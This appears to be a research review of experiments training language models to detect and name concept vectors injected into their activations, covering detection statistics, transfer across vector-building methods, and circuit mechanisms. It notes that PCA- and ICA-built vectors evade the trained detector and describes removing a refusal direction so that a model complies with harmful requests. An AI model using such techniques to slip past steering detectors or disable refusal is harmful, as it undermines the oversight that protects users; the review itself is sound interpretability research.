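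The researchers call all five suites out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data. This overstates the difference, because every suite has a counterpart among the training categories. The 500 training concepts include verbs, adjectives, abstract ideas, technical terms and foreign words, though not the specific ones tested. The largest suite has 65 entries but little variety, since it mostly consists of the same five words (dog, water, sun, bread and friend) in 13 languages. One sample multiple-choice set is about Python code, which is also a test concept, but that set may not have been used in training, since only 69 of the 116 sets were.

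The test vectors were new, so the scores show that the models did not simply memorise the 500 training vectors. They are weaker evidence of how the models would perform on kinds of concept that the training categories never covered.

### Detection at different strengths

Gemma 2 9B detected none of the injections at a strength of 0.5, 56% at a strength of 1, and 94% at a strength of 2.

The training data included 500 examples at a strength of 0.5, each with a target reply that reported the concept, so the 0% shows that the model never learned to give those replies. One explanation is that activations at this strength look almost the same as clean ones. If the model could not separate the 500 weak injections from the 750 clean runs, it would do best to treat them alike and usually answer "no", since clean runs are the majority. If so, the share of clean runs in the training mix helps set the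 strength at which a model starts to report injections. With fewer clean runs, the same training might have produced a model that caught weaker injections but also raised false alarms.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa regard the steep rise as confirmation of their statistical model of detection. The general shape agrees with the model, but the numbers don't. Let d be the shift that a strength of 1 produces, in standard deviations, and t the threshold. The detection rate at strength α is then Φ(αd − t), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The two measured rates give

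d − t = 0.15 (56% at α = 1)

2d − t = 1.55 (94% at α = 2)

so d is about 1.4 and t about 1.25. With those values, the model predicts 29% detection at a strength of 0.5 and false alarms on roughly 10% of clean runs, and the researchers measured 0% for both. The real detector switches on more sharply than the simple formula allows.

The curve also conflicts with the headline score. The percentages for the five suites correspond to whole numbers of replies only if each concept had at least four trials, which matches the four test strengths. Together they give 444 detections in 484 runs, or 91.7%, close to the 90.8% reported for Gemma across five seeds. But with 56% detection at a strength of 1 and 94% at a strength of 2, the average across all four strengths cannot exceed 87.5%, even with perfect detection at 4 and 8. The researchers label the suite scores as results at a strength of 4 alone,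 which would remove the conflict if they ran each concept four times at that strength. The 90.8% would then describe detection of fairly strong injections, and including weaker ones would lower it.

### When the prompt contradicts the vector

In the false-suggestion test, where the question names a different concept from the injected one, Gemma 2 9B gave the correct report on 89% of trials.

A quarter of the open-ended detection examples the model trained on contained the same kind of false suggestion. The 89% therefore shows that it learned to handle misleading questions, but is weaker evidence of how it would respond to other kinds of misleading text. It is also higher than the 78.2% naming rate with ordinary questions. A false suggestion should not make naming easier, so this test probably used stronger injections, easier concepts or a looser standard for a correct answer.

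In a second test, the researchers put the false clue in the background by telling the model that it was discussing concept B. They then injected concept A and asked the usual question. The score fell to 70%, the lowest of the three control tests. Fonseca Rivera and Africa describe this as a fall in identification accuracy and say that strong textual evidence can mislead the model. Their more detailed results suggest that the background text made the model miss injections rather than misidentify them. The model never named the wrong concept in this test, and the paper gives 70% as the *detection* rate at a strength of 2, rising to 84% at a strength of 16. In the printed example, the vector represents "dog", the text is about cats, and the model replies that it detects no anomalies. At a strength of 2, the model missed 30% of injections, compared with 6% in the main strength test.

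The 70% may be closer than the 89% to what a user would see. In the main test, which produced the 89%, the model answers a bare question with nothing else in its context, but in real use there is nearly always a topic already under discussion.

None of these tests includes a false suggestion when no vector is injected. A model that corrects every wrong suggestion when a vector is present could still accept one when there is none. That kind of false alarm would be the easiest for a user to cause by accident.

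### Other layers and token positions

The researchers varied the depth of the injection to check that detection did not depend on one exact setting. They report two sets of detection rates at different depths for Gemma 2 9B and one for Llama 3 8B.

| Injection depth | Gemma 2 9B, main text | Gemma 2 9B, appendix | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 44% | 12% | 35% |
| 50% | 98% | 88% | 35% |
| 67% | 95% | 91% | 88% |
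| 83% | 100% | 87% | 77% |

Gemma detected injections reliably at depths from 50% to 83%, but Llama detected only 35% of them at half depth. The paper's conclusion that all these depths support reliable detection therefore doesn't hold for Llama.

The two Gemma columns disagree most at 25% depth, and Fonseca Rivera and Africa do not explain the difference. The main-text figures come from models they trained and tested at each depth. For the appendix, they mention only injecting at each depth, so those figures may come from one model trained at 67% and tested at every depth. This is a guess, but it would explain why the appendix scores peak at 67%.

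The 44% is not evidence that this version of Gemma detected injections. The researchers report that it claimed an injection on every clean run, and did so "regardless of injection". A model that always claimed an injection would also score 100% on injected runs, so either the injections suppressed some of its claims or the 44% measures something else.

The researchers suggest that early injections fail because the model has not yet formed meaningful representations at that depth, but other evidence makes this doubtful as a general rule. Hahami and colleagues found that untrained Llama 3.1 8B could usually pick out a sentence perturbed at layer 2 of 32. Locating a sentence is a different task, but the result shows that information from an early injection can survive to the output.

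For token positions, the researchers injected at the first, middle or last token of the prompt in Gemma 2 9B.

| Position | Detected | Named | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 88% | 71% | 6% |
| Middle token | 93% | 75% | 4% |
| Last token | 84% | 68% | 5% |

The model still detects the vector when the injection is moved earlier in the prompt, so it does not need the vector at the position where it begins its reply. Attention can carry the signal there.

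The false positives deserve more attention than the detection rates. Clean runs contain no injection at any position, so if the researchers used one trained model throughout, all three false-positive rates measure the same thing and the true rate is near 5%. A model with that rate would have about a 1 in 600 chance of raising no alarm in 125 independent clean runs, so luck is a poor explanation for the 0% in the main results. If they trained a separate model for each position, the last-token row repeats the main experiment and still gives 5%. The researchers do not comment on the difference between 0% and 5%. For Gemma at least, "no false positives" describes one test of 125 runs, and the published evidence supports a rate of around 5% equally well.

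### Why DeepSeek 7B and Llama 3 8B scored lower

DeepSeek 7B detected 95% of injections in the first experiment and 50% in the later one, at the same layer and token position. Llama 3 8B scored 43.3% in the main results and 88% in the depth test, at nearly the same depth. Random variation between training runs cannot explain gaps of about 45 points, since the main detection rates varied by less than two points.

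Fonseca Rivera and Africa address only the low scores in their main results. They note that DeepSeek and Llama models did worse despite similar training, suggest that some architectures may be less suited to the task, and say they do not fully understand which features matter. The same DeepSeek model had already reached 95%, which counts against the architecture explanation, as does Llama's 88%.

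The two DeepSeek experiments differed in several ways. The later experiment's test concepts include abstract ideas, specialist formats and words in 13 languages. Half of the first experiment's examples were clean, compared with an eighth of the later open-ended detection examples, which included noise and false suggestions as well. The injection strengths also differed, because Rivera rescaled the vectors only in the first experiment, and the vectors' natural lengths vary between models.

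The change in strengths could explain much of the drop. A model that misses nearly every injection at strengths of 1 and 2 but catches nearly every one at 4 and 8 would average about 50% over the four strengths and score close to 100% at a strength of 4 alone. DeepSeek's 50.0% and Llama's scores of 43.3% and 88% fit that pattern if the main scores average over all four strengths and the depth test used a strong injection. In that case, both models would be able to detect injections reliably but would need stronger ones, perhaps because their vectors are small relative to their ordinary activations. A plot of detection rate against strength for each model would settle the question, but the researchers show one only for Gemma 2 9B.

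### Replications and training by reward

As of October 2026, no one appears to have independently replicated the seven-model study. The related training studies by Thompson and colleagues and by Hahami and colleagues do not test its figures, so the conflicts between those figures remain unresolved.

No one appears to have trained an injection detector by having a model write its own reports and rewarding the correct ones. This would probably be hard to start with some models. Gemma 2 9B and DeepSeek 7B detected 0.0% of injections before training, so they would be rewarded almost only for saying that they detect nothing on clean runs, and training could strengthen that answer. Qwen 2.5 32B and Llama 3 8B detected about 8%, so they would have some correct reports to build on.

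In the most closely related work that uses reinforcement learning, Bogdan, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), at Anthropic, train two language-model modules together. One turns an activation into a text description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text. The reward depends on how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original, so the researchers never have to write correct descriptions, whereas Fonseca Rivera and Africa had to write one for every training example. The descriptions read as plausible interpretations, even though the training rewards only reconstruction. But they come from a separate module, so the method does not show whether a model can report on a change to its own activations.

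## Whether the trained detector recognises other kinds of perturbation

Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained their seven models to report one kind of perturbation, a concept vector made by subtracting average activations. Someone steering a model could build the vector another way or change the activations without adding a vector. When tested on other perturbations, the trained detector caught vectors that pointed in roughly the same direction as one built by the training method, and missed nearly all the others. A later experiment with different training examples suggests that this limit comes from the examples and not from what models can learn.

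### The best detector under a simple statistical model

The researchers' argument that detection should be learnable comes from classical statistics. Take the activation H at the injection layer and token. For prompts similar to x, they assume that H follows a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and covariance Σ, a matrix that records how much each number in the activation varies and how the numbers vary together. Steering adds αv, which moves the mean and leaves the covariance alone:

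no injection: H' ~ N(μ(x), Σ)

injection: H' ~ N(μ(x) + αv, Σ)

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed activation under injection divided by its probability without one. Its logarithm is

α vᵀΣ⁻¹(H' − μ(x)) − ½α² vᵀΣ⁻¹v

The second term is the same for every activation, so only the first can separate steered runs from clean ones. Without the constant α, it is

s = vᵀΣ⁻¹(H' − μ(x))

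Neyman and Pearson proved in 1933 that, at a given false-positive rate, no test detects more injections than one that reports an injection whenever the likelihood ratio, and therefore s, exceeds a threshold. Engineers call s a matched filter. It subtracts the activation expected for the prompt, shrinks the directions in which activations ordinarily vary a lot, and measures how much of the remainder lies along v.

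Let δ = vᵀΣ⁻¹v. On clean runs s has mean 0 and variance δ, and on steered runs it has mean αδ and the same variance. The gap between the two means, in standard deviations, is the signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = αδ / √δ = α√δ

Suppose δ = 1 and the detector may raise false alarms on 1% of clean runs. The threshold is then 2.33, and the detection rate is 1 − Φ(2.33 − α), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The detection rate is 9% at a strength of 1, 37% at 2 and 95% at 4. If the detector may raise false alarms on only 0.1% of clean runs, the threshold rises to 3.09, and the detection rate falls to 14% at a strength of 2 and 82% at 4.

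Detection depends on the direction of a shift as much as its strength, because a shift is easier to detect in a direction where activations normally vary little. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers that vary independently, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. A vector of length 1 along the first has δ = 1/4, and one along the second has δ = 4. At a strength of 2, their signal-to-noise ratios are 1 and 4, so the same detector catches 9% of injections along the first and 95% along the second.

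When the task is to name the concept, the researchers assume the possible vectors are known. Under that assumption, the best method computes a matched-filter score for each vector, corrects the score for the vector's size, and picks the vector with the highest corrected score.

### Where a transformer departs from the model

Fonseca Rivera and Africa say that the Gaussian model is not exact. A transformer always computes the same activation for a fixed prompt, so the random variation stands in for differences between similar prompts. The formula also needs μ(x) and Σ, which the language model is not given and must learn to approximate during training. The expected activation is hard to estimate at a token where only the perturbed activation is available. The analysis covers only the injection site, so it shows how much information is present there but not whether the later layers can turn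 it into words.

The most serious departure is that the formula assumes a known direction v, while the main test used concepts the detector had never seen. The natural test for a shift in an unknown direction measures the total size of H' − μ(x), adjusted for ordinary variation. That total includes the random variation of every number in the activation, and Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 numbers per token. With a 1% false-positive rate, this test needs a signal-to-noise ratio of about 14 to catch half of all injections, compared with 2.33 for a filter matched to the right direction. A general anomaly detector would therefore need injections about six times as strong as the matched filter would.

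The derivation thus does not explain how the detector recognises new concepts. The most plausible explanation is that the untrained model already has directions for concepts such as "violin" and that training teaches it to report unexpected activity along them. In that case the detector has many filters before it is given a test vector.

The researchers use the model to predict that detection should rise steeply with strength and depend on direction. They report no estimate of Σ or δ for any of their language models, so the predictions concern only the general pattern. The prediction about strength held loosely for Gemma 2 9B, whose detection rate rose more abruptly than the formula allows.

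### Vectors built by other methods

To test the second prediction, Fonseca Rivera and Africa built vectors with other methods and scaled them all to the average length of the training vectors, so that differences in length could not explain any difference in results. For the methods that need many samples, they collected activations from 17 prompts per concept, such as "Define {concept}" and "Write a short story involving {concept}".

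Some of the methods are very similar to the original. K-means sorts the activations into two clusters and subtracts one centre from the other, and the geometric median replaces the average with a value that outliers affect less. The probe methods train a simple classifier to separate the concept's activations from neutral ones and use its weights as the vector.

The remaining methods are based on how activations vary. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which a concept's activations vary most, and independent component analysis (ICA) is used here to pick the component with the most extreme outliers. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) finds the direction that best separates the concept from neutral activations relative to the spread within each group.

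The table gives the cosine similarity, c, between each method's vectors and those built by the training method. The last column is a predicted detection rate, calculated as 1 − Φ(2.33 − 4c) rather than measured. The calculation applies the worked example, at a strength of 4 and a 1% false-positive rate, to a filter matched to the training-method vector. It assumes that activations vary equally in all directions, so the rate depends only on c.

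| Method | Cosine similarity | Measured detection | Matched filter predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference (training method) | 1.000 | 89% | 95% |
| Geometric median | 0.937 | 96% | 92% |
| K-means | 0.913 | 96% | 91% |
| Logistic regression probe | 0.856 | 91% | 86% |
| Support vector machine probe | 0.799 | 89% | 81% |
| Ridge regression probe | 0.699 | 64% | 68% |
| PCA | 0.287 | 1% | 12% |
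| ICA | 0.287 | 3% | 12% |
| LDA | 0.241 | 9% | 9% |
| Random direction | 0.002 | 0% | 1% |

Measured detection closely follows cosine similarity. The researchers report a correlation above 0.9, and it is 0.97 across the ten rows of their table. They describe a threshold at a cosine of 0.6, with at least 67% detection above it and about 0% below, but their table has ridge regression at 64% and LDA at 9%. No method produced a cosine between 0.29 and 0.70, so the data don't show where a threshold would be. The predicted rates have no threshold, yet each is within 12 points of the measured rate.

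Much of the correlation comes from the gap between six methods that score well and four that score near zero. A better test would rotate one concept vector away from its original direction in small steps, keeping its length fixed. Nobody appears to have done this with a trained detector.

PCA and ICA may also score low because their vectors do not point towards the intended concepts. The 17 prompts differ widely in what they request, so the direction of greatest variation for "violin" may separate definitions from short stories and have little to do with violins. Neither method determines the sign of the vector, and a vector with the wrong sign would point away from the concept. The training strengths were all positive, so a model might not report a reversed vector even along a familiar direction. The researchers warn that an adversary could evade detection by using variance-based vectors.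 That is a serious risk only if such vectors still steer the model towards the intended concept, and the paper does not report whether they do.

The LDA result conflicts with the theory. In the formula, s is a dot product with Σ⁻¹v, so among injections of equal length, one along Σ⁻¹v raises s the most. LDA computes that direction when it knows the covariance. A matched filter should therefore detect LDA vectors more easily than the vectors it was built for, but the trained model detected 9% of them. Seventeen prompts per concept are too few to estimate a covariance reliably across thousands of dimensions, so the LDA vectors may have been inaccurate. If they were accurate, the trained detector responds to similarity of direction and does not adjust for ordinary variation as the best detector would.

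### A family of directions

Fonseca Rivera and Africa conclude that the model learned a directional detector, not a generic anomaly detector. A generic detector should respond at similar rates to vectors of the same length, whatever their direction, but detection rates ranged from 0% to 96%.

However, perturbations of equal length can disrupt a model by different amounts. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, points out that a random direction in a large activation space mostly misses the directions the model uses, so it does less damage than a meaningful vector of the same length. For Qwen 2.5 7B, he adjusted the size of a random perturbation until it changed the model's output probabilities about as much as the targeted one did, with average divergences of 0.231 and 0.234. The transfer test has no such adjustment, so even a detector of general disruption could have scored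 low on the PCA and random vectors, because those vectors may have disrupted the model little. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) also gives concept and random vectors the same length relative to the model's typical activations.

The transfer test, like the random-vector controls on untrained models, does not rule out a narrower kind of anomaly detector that responds to any out-of-place concept, such as strong "violin" activity in a prompt unrelated to music. Testing for this would require clean runs with out-of-place text in the prompt, which the researchers did not include.

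### Noise as a labelled negative

On 94% of runs with a random vector of the same length as a concept vector, Gemma 2 9B did not report an injection. The researchers had trained it to answer "no injection" to random vectors, so this result doesn't show that the detector handles unfamiliar perturbations well.

The test vectors were new, and two random vectors in thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, so the model could not have succeeded by memorising the training noise. It learned a general rule to answer "no" to such vectors. The 94% probably means that the model answered "no" to 47 of 50 vectors, which is compatible with a true alarm rate of about 1% to 17%. In the transfer test, random directions set off no alarms.

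These training labels may also explain why the detector missed PCA and ICA vectors. The model was trained to report an injection when the vector represented a concept and to deny one when the vector was random. A direction that resembles neither concept vectors nor clean activations is closer to the random vectors, so the model may have learned to answer "no" to unfamiliar directions. If so, the detector is narrow partly because it was trained to deny random injections.

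### A detector trained on random directions

Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained their models to ignore random vectors, but Ferrara trained a model to report them. He fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B, using a small LoRA adapter, to report whether its computation had changed. The training data had 400 clean examples and 400 perturbed ones. In each perturbed example, the code replaced the layer 16 activation at the first three tokens of the prompt with a different random direction. The model reported every change on 100 directions that were not in the training data, and it raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs. With 100 trials of each kind, the true error rates could still be as high as about 3%.

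A model can therefore learn to report directions that carry no meaning, including ones it was not trained on. This counts against the idea that models can learn to detect only concepts. In a separate test, the untrained version of the same model reported a change on 4.2% of runs with a random direction and on none of its clean runs.

The experiment is limited evidence of a general detector. Replacing an activation erases the original, which is a blunter change than adding a vector to it. Ferrara trained the model to check that his scoring could register a successful detector, so he tested it only on the intervention it had trained on, at the same layer and tokens. He also drew separate prompts for perturbed and clean runs instead of using each prompt in both. Nobody knows whether his model would report an added concept vector, or whether the detector of Fonseca Rivera and Africa would report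 a replaced activation.

Hahami and colleagues also trained some models on random vectors, but to locate a perturbed sentence and not to decide whether a perturbation occurred.

### Ablation without training

For most other interventions, the only evidence comes from models that were not trained to detect perturbations. Ferrara ran the largest test of ablation, which means removing or weakening part of a computation, on eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion weights. His interventions included zeroing activations, weakening single attention heads, and suppressing features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that splits activations into many directions that are easier to interpret.

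The reports' score is the AUROC, the probability that a perturbed run gets a higher detection score than a clean one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5. Two models, tested at several intervention strengths, scored 0.5007 over 11,216 pairs of runs. A wider test of three models, which added attention heads and autoencoder features at six depths, gave 0.5036.

Part of this failure comes from how the models answered. Qwen 2.5 7B almost always answered that nothing had changed, while Mistral 7B reported a change on 95% of perturbed runs and 90% of clean ones. The smallest model gave no usable answer on more than 80% of runs.

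A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, could still separate perturbed from clean runs. Its accuracy at the site of the intervention was 95.8% in Qwen 2.5 7B and 75% in Mistral 7B, and it made no errors on 48 test cases at later layers. Qwen always gave the same answer, but its average confidence was 0.62 when its activations had changed, against 0.86 on clean runs. Detection training might therefore work for ablations too, but nobody appears to have tried it.

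*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also removes model components, one at a time, but does so to find which ones the model needs to detect concept vectors. It does not ask the model to report the removal.

### Dropout and added noise

Untrained models do much better on dropout and noise. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, tested eight open models with 8 to 36 billion weights, applying either dropout or Gaussian noise at every layer to all the tokens of a target sentence. Dropout sets each number in an activation to zero with probability p and divides the rest by 1 − p. With p = 0.5, (4, 2, −1, 3) might become (8, 0, 0, 6). Gaussian noise adds a separate random amount to every number.

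Given two sentences, every model picked the perturbed one about 80% of the time or more once the perturbation was strong enough, and most reached 100%. In a second test, the models saw a single sentence and were asked whether it had been perturbed. When it had not, no model answered "yes" more than 12.6% of the time. At the highest strengths that left simple comprehension intact, most models answered "yes" on at least 66% of dropout trials and 96% of noise trials, but Llama 3.1 8B, Olmo 3.1 32B and Gemma 4 31B did worse.

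A general tendency to answer "yes" does not explain these results. Under the same perturbations, no model answered "yes" more than 17.1% of the time to questions whose correct answer was "no", such as whether an English sentence was in French.

Fornasiere and colleagues also asked the models which of the two perturbations, dropout or noise, they had received. Only Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B improved steadily as both perturbations grew stronger. When the prompt contained labelled examples, all but one of the models learned to some degree to tell dropout from noise, and three exceeded 75% accuracy. This result comes closest to training on these perturbations, but the models learned from the prompt with their weights unchanged, so it does not show what fine-tuning would achieve.

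The finding seems to contradict both Ferrara's null result and *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, in which untrained models located random vectors less often than chance. Differences between the experiments could account for this. Fornasiere and colleagues perturbed every layer across a whole sentence, whereas the mechanistic study added one vector at one layer and one token. Ferrara's main tests also changed a single layer, and his prompts required a formatted answer, whereas Fornasiere and colleagues offered two options. Llama 3.1 8B, the only model tested by both Ferrara and Fornasiere's group, did badly at the yes-or-no task in each study.

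These results raise the possibility that detection training removes an ability the model already had. Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained their models to answer "no" to random vectors, which could also make them less likely to report noise they would otherwise have detected. They did not test this.

### Tests with and without training

The table gives the position as of October 2026. "Trained" means that someone tested a model after fine-tuning it to detect perturbations.

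| Perturbation | Trained models | Untrained models |
|---|---|---|
| Concept vector, average difference | Up to 95.5% detected | Mostly poor, depends on prompt |
| Vectors from clustering or probes | 64% to 96% detected, never trained on | No result found |
| Vectors from PCA, ICA or LDA | 1% to 9% detected, never trained on | No result found |
| One random vector added | 94% ignored, trained as "no injection" | Located less often than by guessing |
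| Activation replaced by a random direction | 100 of 100 detected, trained as a change | 4% reported in a similar test |
| Ablated activations, heads or features | Not tried | At chance |
| Dropout | Not tried | Most models detect it |
| Noise at every layer | Not tried | Most models detect it |
| Vectors for a behaviour | Injected, but detection not scored | No result found |
| Several different concepts at once | Not tried | Not tried |
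| Edited weights | Not tried | Not tried |

Behaviour vectors are the most important gap for safety work, because evaluators usually steer towards a behaviour such as honesty or compliance, not towards a word. Fonseca Rivera and Africa injected a vector for complying with harmful requests into a trained model, but they scored the model's compliance and did not test whether it detected the injection. They list vectors optimised for specific behaviours among the cases their evaluation does not cover. We can't use the cosine results to predict whether the model would detect such vectors, because nobody has measured how closely these align with the concept vectors from training.

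The closest experiment to injecting several concepts at once is the strength comparison by Hahami and colleagues, which injects the same vector into two sentences. If two different concepts were injected at one token, the detector would receive their sum, which may point well away from both. Two perpendicular vectors of equal length have a sum with a cosine of 0.71 to each, about the same as the ridge regression vectors. The sum is also 41% longer than either vector, so the detector might well report an injection but name only one of the concepts, or neither.

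Edited weights pose a different problem because the change is present in every run, so the model has no unedited run to compare against. The nearest work is *Introspection Adapters*, which, as Ferrara notes, trains models to report behaviours that researchers have implanted in them. A model can report a learned behaviour without noticing that anyone changed its weights. Fornasiere and colleagues leave uniform noise and quantization to future work. Quantization stores a model's numbers at lower precision to save memory. Many users run models in that form, and a detector that treated it as tampering would raise an alarm on every one of their runs.

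## What training changes inside the model

Detection training could build new machinery for noticing injections, or it could connect a signal that the model already computes to its answer. Finding traces of an injection inside an untrained model doesn't show which of these happens, because every injection leaves traces. Ferrara's linear probe separated perturbed from clean runs even in a model that always gave the same answer. Better evidence would be components of the untrained model that respond to injections and also affect its reports. To find them, researchers change part of the computation and check whether the report changes.

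### A default "No" in untrained Gemma 3 27B

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* has the most detailed account of such components. It covers Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 62 layers, before any detection training. Macar and colleagues added concept vectors at layer 37 with a strength of 4, and the model reported about 38% of the injections, averaged over 500 concepts. It detected 55 of the concepts at least 90% of the time and never detected 63. It made no false claims of detection on runs without an injection, but that result depends on the trial number in the prompt. The researchers used 1 to 10. With "Trial 30", the model reliably claimed to detect a thought about apples.

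To find which layers matter for detection, the researchers replaced each MLP's output on injected runs with its average output on clean runs. At layer 45, this cut detection from 39.0% to 24.2%, the largest drop at any layer. That MLP was also the only component whose output clearly raised detection when copied from an injected run into a clean one. Replacing the full output of any one attention layer had little effect.

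They then split the MLPs into features using transcoders, separately trained networks that imitate an MLP with many simple units, few of them active at once. The features they call gates push the output towards "No". Gates are most active on clean runs, and the main one, in layer 45, also responds to ordinary text leading up to an emphatic "no". This gate's activity falls as the injection gets stronger, whether the vector is added or subtracted.

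Other features, which the researchers call evidence carriers, become more active as the injection gets stronger. There are hundreds of thousands of them, and they are most common in the layers just after the injection. Some respond to one subject, such as geological terms when the injected concept is granite, and others respond to informal interjections. Evidence carriers lower the activity of the gates, so the model no longer defaults to "No". When the researchers reset all the carriers to their clean values, the main gate's activity roughly doubled.

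| Intervention | Features changed | Detection before | Detection after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset gates to clean values on injected runs | Up to 200 | 39.5% | 10.1% |
| Copy gates' injected values into clean runs | Up to 200 | 0% | 25.1% at most |
| Reset carriers to clean values on injected runs | About 441,000 | 38.6% | 13.8% |
| Copy carriers' injected values into clean runs | All identified | 0% | About 10.5% |

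There are few gates and each matters a good deal, whereas no small group of carriers is necessary. But copying the gates' values into clean runs produces fewer claims than a real injection, so the gates are only part of the mechanism. The transcoders also only approximate the MLPs, so their features may not correspond exactly to the model's own computation.

A general push towards "yes" can't account for these results. If concept vectors worked by pushing along a single "yes" direction, reversing a vector would push towards "no". Macar and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of readily detected concepts and injected the difference between the two vectors in both directions. The model reported an injection both times for 23.3% of these pairs, compared with 3.2% for pairs of poorly detected concepts. Resetting the 200 features that most strongly promote "Yes" also left detection almost unchanged.

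### Where the circuit comes from

The Gemma 3 27B base model produced reports of an injection on 42.3% of clean runs and about as often on injected runs. Its gate features barely showed the pattern of falling activity. Post-training therefore seems to create much of the circuit, even though it did not train the model to detect injections.

The researchers located the stage at which detection emerged in OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model whose developers publish a copy from each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning on example answers, the false-positive rate was 11.5 points higher than the detection rate. After the next stage, direct preference optimization (DPO), the detection rate was 9.8 points higher than the false-positive rate. DPO uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

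They reran this step themselves with 5,000 pairs and got a margin of 14.4 points. Supervised training on the preferred answers alone gave −13.5, and randomly swapping the preferred and rejected answers gave 0.6. The subject of the pairs mattered little, because pairs about code, science or any other single subject gave a positive margin. In Gemma, the same training gave 4.6 points, compared with 38.2 for Google's finished model, so other parts of Google's post-training must matter too.

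Ordinary supervised training didn't teach OLMo to detect injections, but Fonseca Rivera and Africa taught seven models to do so with supervised training on labelled injections. The results are compatible because Fonseca Rivera and Africa's training examples contained the correct report, while OLMo's example answers did not. The results also show that a model can acquire some ability to detect injections without seeing one during training.

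### Attention heads that control whether and where

Zou and colleagues looked for the attention heads (the units that make up each attention layer) that control a model's answer when it has to name which of ten listed words received a vector, or answer "none". They used three untrained models, Qwen3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Copying the outputs of selected heads from one run into another showed which heads affected the answer.

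A search over the middle layers found sets of 32 attention heads, about 3% to 4% of each model's heads, that control whether the model names any position. Copying their outputs from an injected run into a clean one made the model name positions more often, and copying clean outputs into an injected run made it answer "none" more often. The researchers call these gate heads, which are different from the MLP features that Macar and colleagues call gates. The number 32 was partly the researchers' choice, as it was the smallest size they tried at which the selected set clearly outperformed random sets in all three models.

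In a later layer, one head in Llama and two in each of the other models affect which position the model names. These router heads mostly read from the token just after the injected word. When the researchers redirected the heads' attention to another word in the list, that word's position became the most common answer, though the effect was weaker in Gemma.

The researchers also combined the gate heads' outputs from an injection at one position with the router heads' outputs from an injection at another. Qwen named the router heads' position on 38.0% of trials and the gate heads' position on 2.9%, and results for the other two models were similar. When the gate heads had clean outputs, adding injected router outputs did not fully restore position reports, so the model could have information about the location and still answer "none".

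The gate heads also help explain why models locate some concepts much better than others. An attention head compares a query from the token it is writing to with keys from earlier tokens, and reads more from tokens whose keys match the query more closely. Well-located concepts changed the keys by only 8% to 22% more than poorly located ones, but the query picked up the change 20% to 80% more strongly. The difference was mostly in how well the heads read the change, which training could improve without making the change larger.

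Differences between the experiments may explain why attention matters in these findings but had only a small effect in Gemma 3 27B. Zou and colleagues add the vector at a single word in the list, so only attention can carry the information to the last token, where the answer begins. They also change 32 heads across several layers at once, whereas the tests on Gemma 3 27B replaced one attention layer at a time, so other layers may have made up for the loss.

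### Removing the refusal direction

If the untrained model already computes a usable signal, a small intervention should release it. Macar and colleagues tried one that involves no examples of injections at all. They suspected that post-training teaches models to deny having thoughts and that this habit shares machinery with refusing harmful requests. For each layer they computed a refusal direction r, the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones, and removed part of it from the residual stream h:

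h' = h − w (h·r / ‖r‖²) r

Setting w = 1 removes the entire component along r. The researchers used 14 weights for different groups of layers and tuned them so that the model complied with harmful requests and still wrote coherently, not for detection.

Training raised the detection rate at a strength of 2 from 10.8% to 63.8%, nearly six times the original rate. The paper's summary gives this rise as "+53%", meaning 53 percentage points. False positives rose by 7.3 points, so the net gain was 45.7 points. The share of injections that the model both detected and named rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. The share of detected injections that it named hardly changed (43% before and 38% after), so the main effect was to make the model report injections more often.

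After the refusal direction was removed, the main gate feature was still active on clean runs and still turned off under injection. The refusal direction therefore seems to suppress reports through a mechanism separate from the gates.

Results were less consistent in a version of the test on five models, including Gemma 3 27B. At the best combination of layer and strength, the margin over false positives grew by 14.6 points in OLMo, the smallest gain, and 58.2 points in Gemma, the largest. Averaged over layers at a strength of 2, the gain was negligible in OLMo and 32.9 points in Gemma. Removing a random direction of the same size did not help. The researchers estimated these rates from the relative scores of "Yes" and "No", with only ten clean runs per setting, so the false positive estimates are rough.

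### Training a single added vector

In the second intervention, Macar and colleagues trained a single vector and kept all the model's original weights fixed. The vector is added to the output of one MLP on every run, whether or not there is an injection. In Gemma 3 27B, it has 5,376 parameters, compared with many millions in the LoRA adapters of Fonseca Rivera and Africa.

The training set had 8,000 examples, ten injected and ten clean for each of 400 concepts, and the model saw each example once. The injections ranged from layer 29 to layer 55 and from strength 2 to strength 5. The target response was "Yes, I detect an injected thought about the word", followed by the concept, for injected examples and "No, I do not detect an injected thought." for clean ones. The test used 100 held-out concepts.

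The best vector, at layer 29, raised the detection rate by 74.7%, the rate of detecting and naming by 54.7%, and the rate of naming when the admission was already written by 21.9%. These are almost certainly percentage points, because the paper also writes other differences between two rates as percentages. If so, detection must have started at 25.3% or lower, well below the 38% measured at layer 37 with a strength of 4. That is plausible if the test included the weaker settings used in training.

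The false positive rate was 0% for vectors at every layer tested. The researchers chose layer 29 by comparing results on the same 100 concepts, so the 74.7 figure is probably slightly inflated.

This is the strongest evidence that the model had the ability before training. The trained vector is the same on every run, so it cannot contain information about whether an injection has occurred or which concept was injected. The fixed weights must compute both. If the vector simply pushed the model towards answering "yes", it would also have caused false alarms on runs without an injection, and there were none.

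The vector may do more than lower a threshold, however. Macar and colleagues conclude that it mainly amplifies existing components, partly because the injection layers that work best stay roughly the same. But their own tracing shows that, for all 28 concepts they examined, the layer 45 gate feature contributes much less when the vector is present, and the features that drive the report shift to layers 58 to 61. The model's original weights still produce the report, but apparently through different features.

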